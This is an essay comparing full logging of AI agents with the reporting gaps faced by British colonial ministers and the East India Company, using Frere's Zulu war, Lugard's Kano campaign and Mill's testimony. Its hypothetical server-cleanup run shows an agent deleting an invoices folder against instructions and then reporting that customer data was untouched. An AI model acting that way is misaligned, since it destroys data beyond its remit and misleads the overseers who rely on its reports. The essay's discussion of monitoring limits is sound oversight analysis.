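# Whether full logging of AI agents closes the information gap that colonial ministers faced

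## What colonial ministers lacked and what an AI agent's log contains

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a shell, which runs typed commands. The person or body it works for, its principal, usually doesn't watch it work, but sets a task and learns later how it went, often from a few lines the agent wrote. The British ministers responsible for the colonies in the nineteenth century were in the same position. They ruled through governors, commissioners and soldiers thousands of miles away, and knew largely what those officers put in their letters home. This is the dispatch problem, in which a principal depends on reports that arrive late, leave things out and come from the person under supervision.

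Unlike a colonial governor, an AI agent runs on a computer that can store everything the agent reads, writes and does. Full logging means keeping those records for every run (one agent's work on one task), so that people can reconstruct the agent's actions later. With a similar record of a governor's day, a minister might hardly have needed the governor's own account of it, depending on what information the minister lacked.

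### How news reached the minister

The Colonial Office, the London department that ran the colonies, sent governors detailed instructions on official letters in 1825 and collected its guidance in a printed handbook, *Rules and regulations for the information and guidance of the principal officers*, in 1837. *The development of recordkeeping systems in the British Empire and Commonwealth, 1870s–1960s* (Tough and Lihoma, 2012) sums up the practice as "one letter, one subject, one reference". A governor numbered his dispatches in sequence and kept each to a single subject. Each carried a docket, a label giving the date and place of writing, the writer, the minister addressed, the subject and the number of enclosures. Once a year he also sent a Blue Book, a volume of accounts, staff lists and statistics compiled by the colony's chief civil official.

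The Blue Books were part of a wider change. Laidlaw (2012) argues in *Colonial connections, 1815-45* that in these decades London came to rely less on gossip and personal information and more on statistics to understand the empire. The Colonial Office's revised handbook of 1843, *Rules and Regulations for Her Majesty's Colonial Service*, also contains safeguards that a modern engineer would recognise. Governors had to send a duplicate of every dispatch. They also had to send a list of the dispatches in each mail, with further lists every half-year and at the end of the year, so that a clerk in London could spot a missing number. A governor who left his post was not allowed to take any filed documents with him.

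In London a clerk opened the letter, registered it and passed it on for comment. According to *Colonial Office*, a short account attached to The Colonial Despatches' digital edition of letters from Vancouver Island and British Columbia, the senior clerk wrote a minute (a signed or initialled comment) on the letter, suggested how to handle it and drafted the reply, while the Secretary of State was responsible for the decision. Tough and Lihoma write that a junior official normally read the item first and proposed a course of action, and his seniors then added their views. Fewer and fewer papers reached the minister over the years, and those that did came to him beneath a label, some officials' opinions and a draft reply.

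In one exchange between London and Vancouver Island, it took six months to settle a point of office procedure. On 18 July 1856 Henry Labouchere, then Secretary of State, wrote to the island's governor, James Douglas, that he had been breaking the rule of one subject to a dispatch. Douglas apologised on 29 October, 103 days later. The first official in London to minute the apology did so on 14 January, after another 77 days, and wrote only "Put by?", which was office language for filing a paper and doing nothing. Two colleagues added their initials over the following days. Labouchere's initials do not appear, so he may never have seen the answer to the complaint sent in his name.

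### What the minister lacked

Delay is the best-known part of the gap. Messages were slow in both directions, so a minister's order arrived two voyages after the situation he had read about. Faster ships and then the telegraph shortened the delay, but they did not in themselves change who wrote the messages.

A harder problem to fix was that governors chose what to tell London. The Colonial Office told them to write only to the Secretary of State, and people living in a colony could officially write to London only through the governor. If someone complained directly, the Office usually sent a copy to the governor and asked for his report, so the governor supplied the evidence on complaints against himself. Governors wrote at length when they needed money or approval, or expected blame, and briefly otherwise. A researcher who searched the files for news of a major East African famine found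 one short dispatch, which asked for permission to spend money on relief. Sir Charles Adderley, a junior minister at the department in the 1860s, thought that London could judge only on the governor's local information, and that its real powers were to choose a good governor and to dismiss a bad one.

He was overstating it somewhat. Missionary societies, merchants with London agents, naval captains and other government departments also sent in news, so a governor who hid a scandal risked being found out. But these accounts were partial too, and there was no neutral record of events that anyone in London could check them against.

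The volume of incoming correspondence was also a problem. Clerks entered 11,918 incoming items in the daily register in 1855, about 38 for each day of a six-day week, and 74,060 in 1919. There was still only one minister, so his subordinates had more to sort, and a fact could reach the building without reaching anyone who could use it.

The last part of the gap is the fait accompli, an act that nobody can undo by the time the principal hears of it. The 1843 rules let a governor take provisional measures on any matter his instructions had not foreseen, but he could not start a war without the Queen's knowledge "except for preventing or repelling hostilities". An officer who wanted a war only had to call it prevention. Ministers could then disown the campaign or pay for it. Sir Bartle Frere forced that choice on them in southern Africa in 1879, as did Frederick Lugard in Northern Nigeria in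 1903. Better reporting alone does not help here, because even a complete and honest account is of limited use to a minister once the invasion has begun.

### One run, line by line

A short hypothetical example shows what record an agent leaves. A developer at a software firm asks an agent to free up space on a server whose disk is nearly full.

The transcript, which is the stored text of the run, begins at 09:14:02 with the instruction to free at least 20 gigabytes and leave customer data alone. The next entry is the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The agent writes that the biggest folder is the natural place to start, so it will list the folders by size. The entry at 09:14:09 is a tool call, the exact text of the command that the agent sends to the shell. The result follows, and its text comes from the shell rather than the agent. It lists a 31-gigabyte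 folder called "exports_old" at the top and, on the fourteenth line, a subfolder of "exports_old" called "invoices_2025".

The agent then reasons that nothing in the big folder has changed since March, that the folder's name suggests leftovers, and that deleting it would meet the target in one step. It does not mention the invoices. At 09:14:31 it sends the delete command, and the shell returns no error. A last check shows the disk is 58 per cent full. At 09:14:40 the agent writes in its final report that it freed 31 gigabytes by removing old temporary files and that customer data was not affected.

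That final report is like a colonial dispatch. It is brief and well organised, the agent under supervision wrote it, and its remark about customer data is unsupported. A developer who reads only the report learns about as much as a minister did, but sooner.

The rest of the transcript is a record no minister ever had. It contains the agent's exact command and the server's exact reply, including the line that the agent passed over. A governor could enclose other people's reports with his dispatch, but he chose which ones. The program that runs the agent stores every result as events happen, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and whether or not the result supports the agent's account. The transcript also includes the agent's deliberation, or at least text that looks like deliberation. The developer can have all of it within a second, at almost no cost.

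A transcript alone can still be incomplete. If the agent had written and run a small program, the transcript would contain the program and its output, but no separate entry for each file the program touched. Full logging therefore also includes system records of which files changed, which machines the server contacted, and whose password was used. These logs need to be stored out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can delete a folder of invoices could otherwise delete a folder of logs.

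### Where the log stops

The chain of thought is the least reliable part of the record, though the most tempting to rely on. The model writes it before acting, but it need not be the cause of the act. The transcript does not show the calculations inside the model that determine each next word. Those calculations may have given the invoices some weight and the 20-gigabyte target more, or the fourteenth line may have had no effect on the choice. The transcript would be the same in either case. Some vendors also withhold the raw reasoning and give customers a summary, so the reader again depends on another writer's account. Some recent models have also become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The commands and results avoid these problems because they show that the folder was deleted, whatever happened inside the model.

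A log also can't show what the agent would have done with a different instruction. To find out whether it would still have deleted the folder if he had mentioned invoices, the developer has to run it again. But a language model usually picks each piece of text partly by chance, from a list of weighted options, so even the original instruction may lead to a different run. The vendor may also have changed or withdrawn the model since then, and the server has changed too, because "exports_old" is no longer on it.

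A partial replay avoids part of this problem. The developer gives the model the stored transcript up to the moment before the deletion, using the recorded results instead of a live server, and has it choose the next step a hundred times. If it deletes the folder in 70 of them, he learns something about the model's tendencies but still cannot tell what caused the deletion at 09:14:31. The replay also soon breaks down, because once the model chooses a command that was not in the original run, the log contains no result for it, and somebody must rebuild the server or make up the reply.

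Logs can also miss what happens around the agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that logs usually record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that many serious failures come from elsewhere, such as unclear roles, bad delegation or a breakdown in human oversight. In the invented run, the transcript does not show who gave the agent permission to delete files, or whether the developer looked at anything beyond the last line. Colonial files are better on this point. The minutes and initials on Douglas's apology show who handled it in London, on which day, and what they decided.

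### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum for logging by the systems it classes as high-risk, but this falls well short of full logging. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, help the maker follow the product after sale, and help the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. The article does not mention chains of thought.

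Article 19 requires the provider, the company that makes the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, sets the same minimum for deployers. None of these rules applies yet. According to an annotated text of *Article 12*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as medical devices. A coding agent inside a software firm would ordinarily belong to neither group.

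The Act treats reading the logs separately from keeping them. Article 14 requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by overriding or stopping them. Deployers must then assign this oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. A firm that stored every log for six months and never opened one would have met the duty to keep them but might well have failed in the duty to monitor, though neither article specifies how much of a log anyone has to read. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It calls instead for a named reviewer with the power to decide, a trigger for stepping in, and a record of what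 happened when the system went wrong.

### The claim, the counterclaim and five conditions

The argument for logging is that the problem with colonial dispatches came from relying on paper and ships, and that computers have solved it. A log removes the delay because it records an act almost as soon as it happens. It also removes the control that a colonial officer had over the contents of a dispatch, because the surrounding program, not the agent, determines what is stored.

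The counterclaim starts from oversight bandwidth, the amount of agent activity that the responsible people can examine and act on in a given time. Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a firm has 1,000 runs a day and each leaves a transcript of 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one transcript takes five hours to read. Reading the whole day's output would take 5,000 hours, or 625 people working eight-hour days and doing nothing else. Five reviewers can read eight transcripts a day. If one of the thousand runs deleted the invoices and the reviewers pick at random, they have a 1 in 125 chance of opening it. They will therefore read the final reports instead, or have another AI system choose and summarise transcripts. Either way, they will see what the writer of a report or summary selected, as ministers did when they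 relied on clerks.

Defenders of logging have a good reply, which is that people need not read a record through for it to be useful. A developer can search a thousand transcripts for delete commands in seconds, and no minister could search a colony. Logs that nobody opened in March are still there for an inquiry in June. But a search needs someone who knows what to look for, and an inquiry usually begins after the damage. The dispute is therefore less about what logs contain than about whether the right person finds the right line while it still matters. For a record to inform a principal, five things have to be true:

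1. The act is recorded. Some entry exists from which a person could tell what the officer or agent did.
2. The record is unaltered. Nobody, the agent included, has edited it or thinned it out since.
3. It arrives in time, that is, while the principal can still prevent the harm or repair it.
4. Someone competent reads it, and understands what the entry means.
5. Someone with authority acts on it.

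If any one of the conditions fails, the principal is in the same position as the minister. The invented run meets the first condition, and also the second if the agent cannot reach the logs. The third depends on what the firm did beforehand. The agent deleted the invoices 29 seconds after the instruction, too soon for anyone reading the log to step in unless the system had held the command for approval. A backup would give the developer days to restore them, but he would still have to notice the loss from a line in the middle of a listing that he has no particular reason to open.

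## Frere in 1879 and Lugard in 1903: ministers before and after the telegraph

If slow ships were the main weakness of colonial dispatches, faster messages should have given ministers control of their officers. Comparing two wars gives a rough test of this. Sir Bartle Frere attacked the Zulu kingdom in January 1879, when a message between London and Natal, the neighbouring British colony, took two and a half to five weeks. Frederick Lugard attacked the emirates of Kano and Sokoto in 1903, when he could exchange telegrams with London within days.

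### Frere's ultimatum

Frere took office in March 1877 as High Commissioner for South Africa, with orders to bring the region's colonies, Boer republics and African states into a confederation under Britain. That year Britain annexed one of the republics, the Transvaal, and inherited its dispute with the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, over grazing land. In February 1878 Sir Henry Bulwer, the lieutenant-governor of Natal, appointed a commission to settle the boundary, and it largely upheld the Zulu claim. *An Imperial High Commissioner and the Making of a War* (Colenbrander, 1979) argues that Frere had supported the inquiry because he expected it to reject the Zulu claim and so justify a war he already planned. Frere then kept the findings to himself for more than five months.

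On 11 December 1878 British envoys met thirteen Zulu delegates on the bank of the Tugela river. They read out the boundary award, adjourned for an hour, and came back with an ultimatum. The Zulu king, Cetshwayo, had 20 days to hand over several men accused of crimes on the border and pay fines in cattle. He had 30 days to accept a second set of demands, which included disbanding his army and ending the rules that kept his soldiers from marrying. Colenbrander thinks Frere must have known that Cetshwayo could not agree to this second set. British troops crossed the border on 10 or 11 January 1879, and on 22 January a Zulu army destroyed their camp at Isandlwana.

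### How long the messages took

Natal had no cable to Europe, so a telegram from London went by wire to an Atlantic island such as Madeira or St Vincent, by steamer to Cape Town, and by wire again to Natal. A letter went the whole way by sea. The dates below come from Martineau's sympathetic biography, *The Life and Correspondence of Sir Bartle Frere* (1895), and from Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Sir Michael Hicks Beach was the Secretary of State for the Colonies.

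| Message | Sent | Received | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks Beach doubts that he can spare more troops (telegram) | 12 October 1878 | 4 November | 23 |
| Frere asks for them again (telegram) | 5 November | 23 November | 18 |
| Hicks Beach repeats the refusal and advises against a Zulu war (letter) | 7 November | 13 December | 36 |
| Hicks Beach will send troops, for defence only (telegraphed summary of a dispatch) | 21 November | 14 December | 23 |
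| Frere sees little hope of avoiding war (dispatch) | 10 December | about 15 January 1879 | 36 |

Hicks Beach's letter of 7 November reached Frere two days after Frere's envoys had delivered the ultimatum. The letter took 36 days to arrive, including one lost when somebody mislaid the mailbag in the Durban post office.

London was just as far behind. On 16 December an MP asked about a Reuters report that Frere had sent Cetshwayo, the Zulu king, an ultimatum. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach replied that his last telegram from Frere was dated 19 November. In it Frere said only that he had asked Cetshwayo to send people to receive the award "and further communications regarding our future relations". Hicks Beach supposed that the newspapers were calling this message an ultimatum, and told the House there was "good reason to hope that it may lead to a peaceful settlement". The envoys had read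 out the actual ultimatum five days earlier. At the speeds in the table, even the Reuters report must have left South Africa before then.

According to Colenbrander, the Colonial Office received a copy of the ultimatum on 2 January. That was too late to stop the invasion, because a telegram that took 23 days would have had to leave London by about 18 December to reach Frere before the troops moved. On 16 December the minister was still hoping for a settlement. He dated his reply to Frere's dispatch of 10 December 23 January, the day after Isandlwana. In it, as a member quoted it in Hansard, he wrote that the government had not yet been able to examine the whole case.

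Frere blamed the mail. On 23 December he wrote to Robert Herbert, an official at the Colonial Office, that if the "pressing exhortations to avoid war" had reached him before he left Cape Town, it was "just possible" that he could have put the war off. This is hard to reconcile with his own dispatch of 10 December, which quoted the government's statement, in a dispatch of 17 October, that with prudence and "reasonable compromise" a war with Cetshwayo could be averted. So the day before his envoys met the Zulu delegates, Frere had his government's view in writing and was arguing with it. Faster mail would have given him more warnings of the same kind. It would have helped Hicks Beach more, because he could have sent a plain order to stop once he saw the terms.

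Ministers also didn't always use the fastest means of communication they had. If Hicks Beach's letter of 7 November had travelled as fast as his telegrams, it would have reached Frere around the end of the month, about eleven days before the ultimatum. When Frere's urgent telegram arrived on 23 November, nobody telegraphed back. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach later told the Commons that his dispatch of 21 November had already practically answered it, and that a telegram to Madeira could not have caught an earlier ship.

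### What Frere chose to tell London

London received plenty of documents. On 8 December, three days before the ultimatum, Frere wrote to Hicks Beach, "I send you officially much more than you will care to read", referring to the documents about the terms. He explained that they could have been much shorter, but he had wanted Bulwer's support, and Bulwer required proof of every step. The file was long mainly because two officials in Natal had been arguing. At the usual pace of the mail, Frere's letter would have reached London around 13 January, when the troops were already in Zululand.

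Frere was also open about what he wanted. In August he had told Hicks Beach "You must be master" as far as the Portuguese frontier. On 28 October he wrote that peace now depended "simply on the caprice of an ignorant and bloodthirsty despot". Martineau, who emphasizes this frankness, points out that until October Hicks Beach had written nothing to suggest that he disagreed, and says that the minister's later dispatches read like those of a man who had lost his memory.

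Frere was less frank with his evidence. In September 1878 some Zulus seized two men, Smith and Deighton, who were surveying a disused road on the border, and released them unharmed after about an hour and a half. Colenbrander found that Frere at first thought little of this. Later, with no new facts that Colenbrander could find, Frere called it "a most serious insult and outrage" and demanded a fine of 100 cattle for it in the ultimatum. Frere also gave the impression that Cetshwayo had killed many Christian converts as part of a campaign against the missionaries, but reports from the time mention three executions, two of them for crimes. Much of the worst news about Zululand came from missionaries who hoped for British intervention.

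Frere's delay in releasing the boundary award is the most damaging case. While he withheld it, he asked London for troops because tension with the Zulus was rising, partly as a result of the delay. A minister who read only the requests would have learned of the tension but not of Frere's part in causing it.

Sir Charles Dilke, the Liberal member who led the attack on Frere in Parliament, alleged another omission. According to Hansard, he said that Frere had reported the Transvaal government's opinion in favour of war but not Natal's in favour of peace. Frere wasn't London's only source, however. A member who defended him said that until Frere arrived in Natal in September, Bulwer wrote to the Colonial Office from there, and that ministers naturally gave Bulwer more attention. Frere seems to have minded not being the only source. In the dispatch of 10 December he remarked that he did not know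 what information the government might have "other than what has passed through me". He also passed on opinions he disagreed with. On 23 December he told Hicks Beach that John Colenso, the Bishop of Natal, thought the king would give in.

The cabinet read Frere's arguments, weighed them against other information, and twice refused him troops, so false reports had not talked the minister into a war. But the cabinet lacked the one fact it needed in order to act, which was that Frere was about to set terms the king could not accept and a deadline for accepting them. Frere could have said so in his telegram of 19 November. He wrote instead of "further communications regarding our future relations", which was true but gave the minister almost no information.

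### What Parliament and the government did

Ministers criticised Frere but kept him in his post. On 11 March 1879 Joseph Chamberlain, then an opposition member, said in the Commons that Frere had explained why he began hostilities "without waiting for the assent of Her Majesty's Government". Hansard records that Hicks Beach replied that he was "not quite prepared to endorse" this description. Eight days later the government sent Frere a formal censure.

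Dilke opened his debate on 27 March with a motion regretting that Frere had presented the ultimatum without authority, that the war had begun without pressing need or proper preparation, and that ministers had kept Frere in charge after censuring him. Another member, Colonel Mure, moved an amendment that blamed the government in London for sending too small a force into Zululand, even though it had "full information" about the strength of the Zulu army and Frere and his general had warned that war was coming.

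Frere's defender on the second night replied, according to Hansard, that this was the worst possible moment to recall a governor. He conceded that if Frere had disobeyed any orders, even his great career should not have saved him. But he argued that Frere had acted without orders, and that his offence "was in no sense acting against orders".

The government won the vote. The House of Lords had already rejected a similar attack by a majority of 95. In mid-1879 ministers sent Sir Garnet Wolseley to take over Natal, the Transvaal and Zululand, leaving Frere with only the Cape. A new Liberal government recalled Frere in 1880. *The Agency Problem of Empire* (Hill 2010), a conference paper on how London controlled its governors, puts the cost of the war at £4.9 million. For comparison, the Cape's imports from Britain in 1871 came to £2 million.

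### Lugard and the working telegraph

Hicks Beach wrote to Disraeli, the prime minister, in November 1878 that he could not really control Frere without a telegraph, and added in brackets that he didn't know that he could with one. The cable reached Natal at the end of 1879, too late to show whether it would have helped him control Frere, so Northern Nigeria is a better test.

Lugard had been High Commissioner of Northern Nigeria since 1900. Britain claimed the whole territory but did not yet control the large Muslim emirates in the north. Kano was the richest of these, and Sokoto was the most senior. In October 1902 an official of Keffi, a smaller town, killed a British officer named Moloney and fled to Kano, where the emir sheltered him. Lugard began to prepare a campaign.

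In the usual account, Lugard had told London in general terms that he expected trouble with Kano but had not asked for permission to attack it, and the Colonial Office first heard of an expedition from a press report in December. Joseph Chamberlain, who had pressed Hicks Beach about Frere 24 years before, was now Colonial Secretary, but he was touring South Africa, so his deputies dealt with it. They didn't want a war, and asked Lugard to explain himself. He answered that his advanced garrison was in danger, and that holding back now would look like weakness and invite an attack. They reluctantly consented. Lugard's troops took Kano on 3 February 1903 and Sokoto on 15 March.

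If that account is right, London knew of the plan more than a month before Kano fell and could have sent an order to stop within days. Hicks Beach had no such chance, because he learned what Frere had done only afterwards. Yet the officials still depended on Lugard for the most important facts, such as how exposed the garrison was and what the emir intended, and the telegraph brought them his version sooner. By the time they had to decide, he had also begun to gather his force. Cancelling the campaign then carried its own risks, which he was best placed to describe, and that was enough for it to go ahead.

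### Governors' pay and the spread of the cable

Two wars can't establish a general rule, and Kano is hard to compare with Isandlwana because it went well for Britain. Hill offers a broader but indirect test, which starts from the economic idea of an efficiency wage. An employer who can't watch a worker may pay him more than he could earn elsewhere, so that he has more to lose if he is dismissed. The longer bad news takes to arrive, the longer a misbehaving governor keeps drawing the extra pay, and the less he loses by being dismissed.

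Ignoring interest, a dismissed governor loses B × (n − x), where B is his extra pay per year over his next best job, n is the number of years he could otherwise have expected to serve, and x is the delay before London can dismiss him. If B is £500 and n is ten years, he loses £5,000 if dismissed instantly, but £4,750 if the news and the order together take six months. A cable shortens x, so London could deter him just as well with a smaller B. If the Colonial Office used pay this way, salaries should have fallen when the telegraph arrived.

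Hill collected 2,581 salary observations from the Colonial Office's published lists from 1864 to 1910 and compared each colony's salaries before and after the telegraph reached it. He treats the timing as close to accidental, because ships laid the cable outward from England and connected colonies in the order they lay along the route. London was therefore not choosing the colonies with troublesome governors first.

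Salaries fell by an estimated £34 a year after connection, with a standard error of £30, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a cut of about £93 to a rise of about £25. For full governors alone, the estimate was £20, with a standard error of £44. Neither estimate differs reliably from zero, and both are small compared with the average salary of £3,358 for a full governor in Africa. Hill concludes that London relied on settlers, who lived near the governor and could see what he did, rather than on pay to keep governors honest. Colonies with many settlers gained elected governments with control over domestic policy, from Nova Scotia in 1848 to the Cape in 1872 and Natal in 1893.

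The paper is a draft, and it measures governors' pay rather than their obedience. Governors might have behaved much better after the cable arrived even if their salaries stayed at their customary level. The result does show that the Colonial Office did not change their terms of employment because of the telegraph. Hill's reasoning is perhaps more useful than his regression. He notes that faster messages let London respond sooner to misconduct it knows about, but don't make it more likely to find out, since a dishonest governor will alter his report.

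His alternative also had limits. Northern Nigeria had no settler electorate to watch Lugard, and Frere dismissed the Cape's elected government.

### Did ministers want to know?

Frere's dismissal of the Cape ministry, which London backed, is one reason to doubt that ministers in London were simply uninformed. During a frontier war in early 1878, Frere and the Cape's prime minister, John Molteno, fell out over who should command the colony's troops. On 6 February, ten months before the ultimatum, Frere sacked the whole ministry on his own authority. According to Laband (2013), in *The Direction of the Whole of the Forces Available*, this had no precedent in a self-governing colony. The Colonial Office upheld the decision, and Hicks Beach sent Frere his "warm approval" and the government's thanks.

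The correspondence about the Zulus can be read in the same way. In July Hicks Beach was pleased that troops were moving to Natal, where they could enforce the boundary award if necessary. In early October he wrote that of course Cetshwayo must be "kept in order". Dilke told the Commons that the government had known early in September that all the arrangements for an offensive war were complete, and must have been very remiss if it did not see what Frere intended. In the later messages, as Martineau reports them, Hicks Beach refused troops, counselled patience and limited the reinforcements to defence, but he never flatly forbade an ultimatum. Whether or not he intended it, a minister who writes like this can wait for the outcome of a war before saying whether he supported it.

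A preference for not knowing does not explain the cabinet's conduct in 1878 well. Britain was already fighting in Afghanistan, and Hicks Beach asked for a postponement because he feared a war in Europe as well. A government that secretly wanted the Zulu war would hardly have chosen that winter or refused the troops needed to win it. Ministers more likely shared Frere's general aim, disliked his timing and never put a firm limit in writing. The explanation fits 1903 better, because officials then had time to say no and consented to a campaign that delivered territory Britain already claimed.

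Frere knew his superiors would judge him by results. On 14 December, three days after the ultimatum, he wrote to his wife that unless everything succeeded "they would throw me overboard, as Jonah". Hill remarks that the empire often promoted men who disobeyed and won, and the annexation of Sind in 1843 had followed much the same pattern. Lugard won, and later governed Hong Kong and then Nigeria.

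## The East India Company, which put its whole government in writing

Frere and Lugard largely controlled what London knew because they wrote the dispatches. The East India Company, which began as a trading company and governed British India until 1858, guarded against this by making its officers send home almost everything they wrote to one another. In London, it employed professional readers, including the philosopher John Stuart Mill, to examine the papers. This system is probably as close as any colonial government came to full logging.

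Two bodies in London supervised India. The Court of Directors, with 24 members elected by shareholders, ran the Company. The Board of Control, a government department under a minister called the President, received copies of the letters from India and could alter the directors' replies before they went out. The replies went to the Governor-General and his council in Calcutta, or to the governors and councils of Bombay and Madras.

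### What the officers wrote and who read it

Mill described the system to a House of Lords committee in June 1852, in evidence that appears in his *Writings on India* (1990). An officer at an Indian prince's court reported in writing to the governor above him. On important questions, the governor and each member of his council then wrote an opinion with reasons, and the file went to London with the losing side's arguments still in it. A director could therefore see who had objected to a decision and why, which was usually impossible for a colonial minister who had only one governor's dispatch.

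The British Library's *East India Company General Correspondence* fills 1,655 volumes, dated 1602 to 1859. Mill told the Lords that officials in India wrote at great length because they had to write quickly. Around 1830 they received an order to enter an abstract of every letter in a book, but he thought the order had made very little difference to the length of their letters.

Moir (1990), in *Mill on India*, reprints an account by James Melvill, the Company's Secretary, of how the Company handled dispatches from India. Each dispatch reached London with a "collection", a bundle of the earlier correspondence on the subject and the Indian government's recent proceedings. The department responsible wrote an abstract of the dispatch and sent copies to the Chairman, the Deputy Chairman and the directors on the relevant committee. Unless the matter was routine, an official got the Chairmen's instructions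 before drafting a reply.

The draft then went unofficially to the President of the Board, who could change it, and came back to the Chairmen. The committee usually had it and the supporting papers for a week, and then the full Court had it for another week. After that the Board had up to two months to approve or alter it officially. At least 13 directors had to sign the final version.

The Examiner's Office did most of the drafting. *The East India House, 1784-1834*, a chapter by the historian C. H. Philips (1940), describes how one Examiner, Samuel Johnson (not the author of the dictionary), drafted the replies on almost every subject until 1804 with the help of five clerks. In 1819 the directors brought in three outsiders: the historian James Mill, the novelist Thomas Love Peacock and a retired judge, Edward Strachey. James Mill's son John Stuart joined in 1823, aged 17. When he became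 Examiner in 1856, he had five senior assistants, two junior drafters and about sixteen clerks.

The directors depended heavily on these men. One of the Lords asked Mill how the Chairman could read all the papers. Mill agreed that somebody always gave the Chairman the substance, in a memorandum or a proposed letter, and that on ordinary business the same official generally suggested the answer too. Johnson had told an earlier inquiry that he drew up the political replies and rarely received directions from the Chairmen, although several Chairmen claimed to supervise the work personally.

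So the men in charge often worked from a summary, as Labouchere did at the Colonial Office. But the Company official who wrote the summary had not made the decisions it described, and had less reason to make them look good than a governor reporting on his own. The directors could also check the summary against the collection, which lay on the committee's table for a week.

### Mill's argument

When the Lords asked Mill why the system worked well, he answered that probably the most important cause was that "the whole Government of India is carried on in writing". He called this "a greater security for good government than exists in almost any other government". Over two days of questions he gave the rest of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

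1. Officers in India record their orders, their acts and their reasons, and send the original correspondence to London.
2. The British public cannot keep watch on them, because it knows little about India and takes little interest in it. Indians had no elected assembly through which to do so, and Mill thought they were not ready for one.
3. The check must therefore come from people who know India and examine its papers as a profession.
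4. These readers should have as little as possible to gain from bad government. Mill thought it next to impossible to find a body in England with a strong interest in governing India well, so he settled for this.
5. They also need a motive to read carefully. The Board could overrule the directors, who could influence it only by having better reasons than the minister.

Mill relied on the "habitual examination of all papers of any importance" by people specially devoted to it, so a record that nobody examined would have been of little use to him. He later made a general rule of relying on such people in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wrote that the most one people can do for the good government of another is to give the job to some of its best men, and that public opinion at home cannot guide them much.

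Mill was defending his employer while Parliament considered whether to renew its powers. The directors raised his salary by £200 in 1854, apparently in connection with this defence, according to Moir. His praise of the system is therefore weaker evidence than the several admissions he made under questioning.

### Gaps in the record

The Company's officers did not report quite everything to London. Mill said that in earlier years many subjects had gone "unreported altogether", and that London had to demand quarterly letters covering everything the officers had not reported separately. If an officer left something out of both the separate reports and the quarterly letters, a reader in London had no obvious way to notice.

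The Company also documented its decisions less carefully in London than in India. The Court of Directors usually recorded a director's opinion only when he dissented, and Moir found hardly any surviving record of the instructions that Chairmen gave Mill before he wrote a draft. Historians can often find out why a councillor in Bombay voted as he did, but not why the Chairman wanted a particular reply.

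The Board could send secret orders about wars and treaties through a separate channel, the Secret Committee, which consisted of the two Chairmen and one senior director. The other directors might see the papers later, but Mill admitted that the papers were not always complete and that important ones sometimes never reached them. The routine of abstracts, collections and committees therefore covered invasions less well than roads, schools and pensions.

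Even a complete file contained mainly what officials knew. Mill said that the home government had all the knowledge "that the local authorities can supply", but this left out whatever Indians did not tell them. He thought Indians with a just grievance should be able to get justice in London "on a review of the papers", without sending anyone to speak for them. But, as at the Colonial Office, most of the papers came from the accused officials. When the Bengal army mutinied in 1857, the directors had what Mill considered probably the most complete record of any government, yet they still had to order an inquiry in India into the causes.

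### Could the readers keep up?

In the early nineteenth century, East India House could not keep up with its correspondence. According to Philips, the dispatches received and sent filled 4,688 folio pages in 1793 and 11,218 in 1812. He puts the correspondence at double that by 1830, or nearly five times the 1793 figure. The staff at East India House only doubled, from about 150 in 1784 to nearly 300 in 1833. Replies were two years behind by 1807, and the military department was still two years behind in 1813.

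Yet these numbers are small compared with AI logs. If a handwritten folio page held 300 words, which is a guess, the dispatches of 1812 came to about 3.4 million words. The firm in the earlier example produces 1,000 transcripts a day, and 45 of them would contain as many words. The figure leaves out the collections, which must have been bulkier, but a handful of examiners could at least read every dispatch.

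Mill seems to have managed the work comfortably. East India House kept hours of ten to four, and in June 1837 he wrote to Thomas Carlyle that he had cleared his arrears and that new work was arriving more slowly than he could do it. He was using the spare time to work on his *System of Logic*, which he wrote on Company stationery. He drafted 34 dispatches that year, but in 1844 he drafted 88, which filled about 2,120 pages.

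The procedure caused much of the delay. Philips found that the collection and the first draft rarely took less than six months to prepare, and that the Board usually kept the draft for another three or four. If the voyage took five months each way, an officer would have waited about a year and a half for an answer, even with no backlog. Philips calls the system "clumsy and slow" and says it allowed more discussion than the subjects needed.

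Replies were faster by 1852. Melvill told the Lords that the Court and the Board took urgent questions out of the usual course, and that replies often reached India within six months of the original letter. The Company had begun to sort its reading by urgency, though it relied on the government of India to raise the urgent questions.

The Chairmen had already conceded the main weakness in an 1829 letter to Lord Ellenborough, the President of the Board. They wrote that, except on general policy and personal cases, instructions rarely reached India "before the time for acting upon them is gone by". They argued that their review was still useful because a judgment on past acts became a rule for future ones. Ellenborough introduced changes in 1830 that sped up the correspondence. In 1844, when he was Governor-General, the directors used their power to dismiss him.

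### Sind, 1843

Ellenborough arrived in India as Governor-General in 1842, soon after Afghan forces destroyed a British army retreating from Kabul. He sent General Sir Charles Napier to Sind, the country along the lower Indus in what is now Pakistan, and put him in charge of both the troops and the negotiations. The amirs who ruled Sind had treaties with the Company. In the usual account, Ellenborough left Napier to judge whether certain hostile letters came from them. Napier decided on thin evidence that they did, and pressed a harsher treaty on the amirs while his troops advanced. He defeated them at Miani on 17 February 1843 and again near Hyderabad on 24 March, and Ellenborough annexed most of the country.

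James Outram, the officer who negotiated with the amirs, had objected in writing to the way Napier was treating them. He later complained that Napier had failed to pass on the notes of his last meetings with them in time. Napier had to send his reasons to London, but he kept his frankest opinion in his private journal. He wrote there before the war that Britain had no right to seize Sind and would do so anyway. His brother published the journal after Napier's death.

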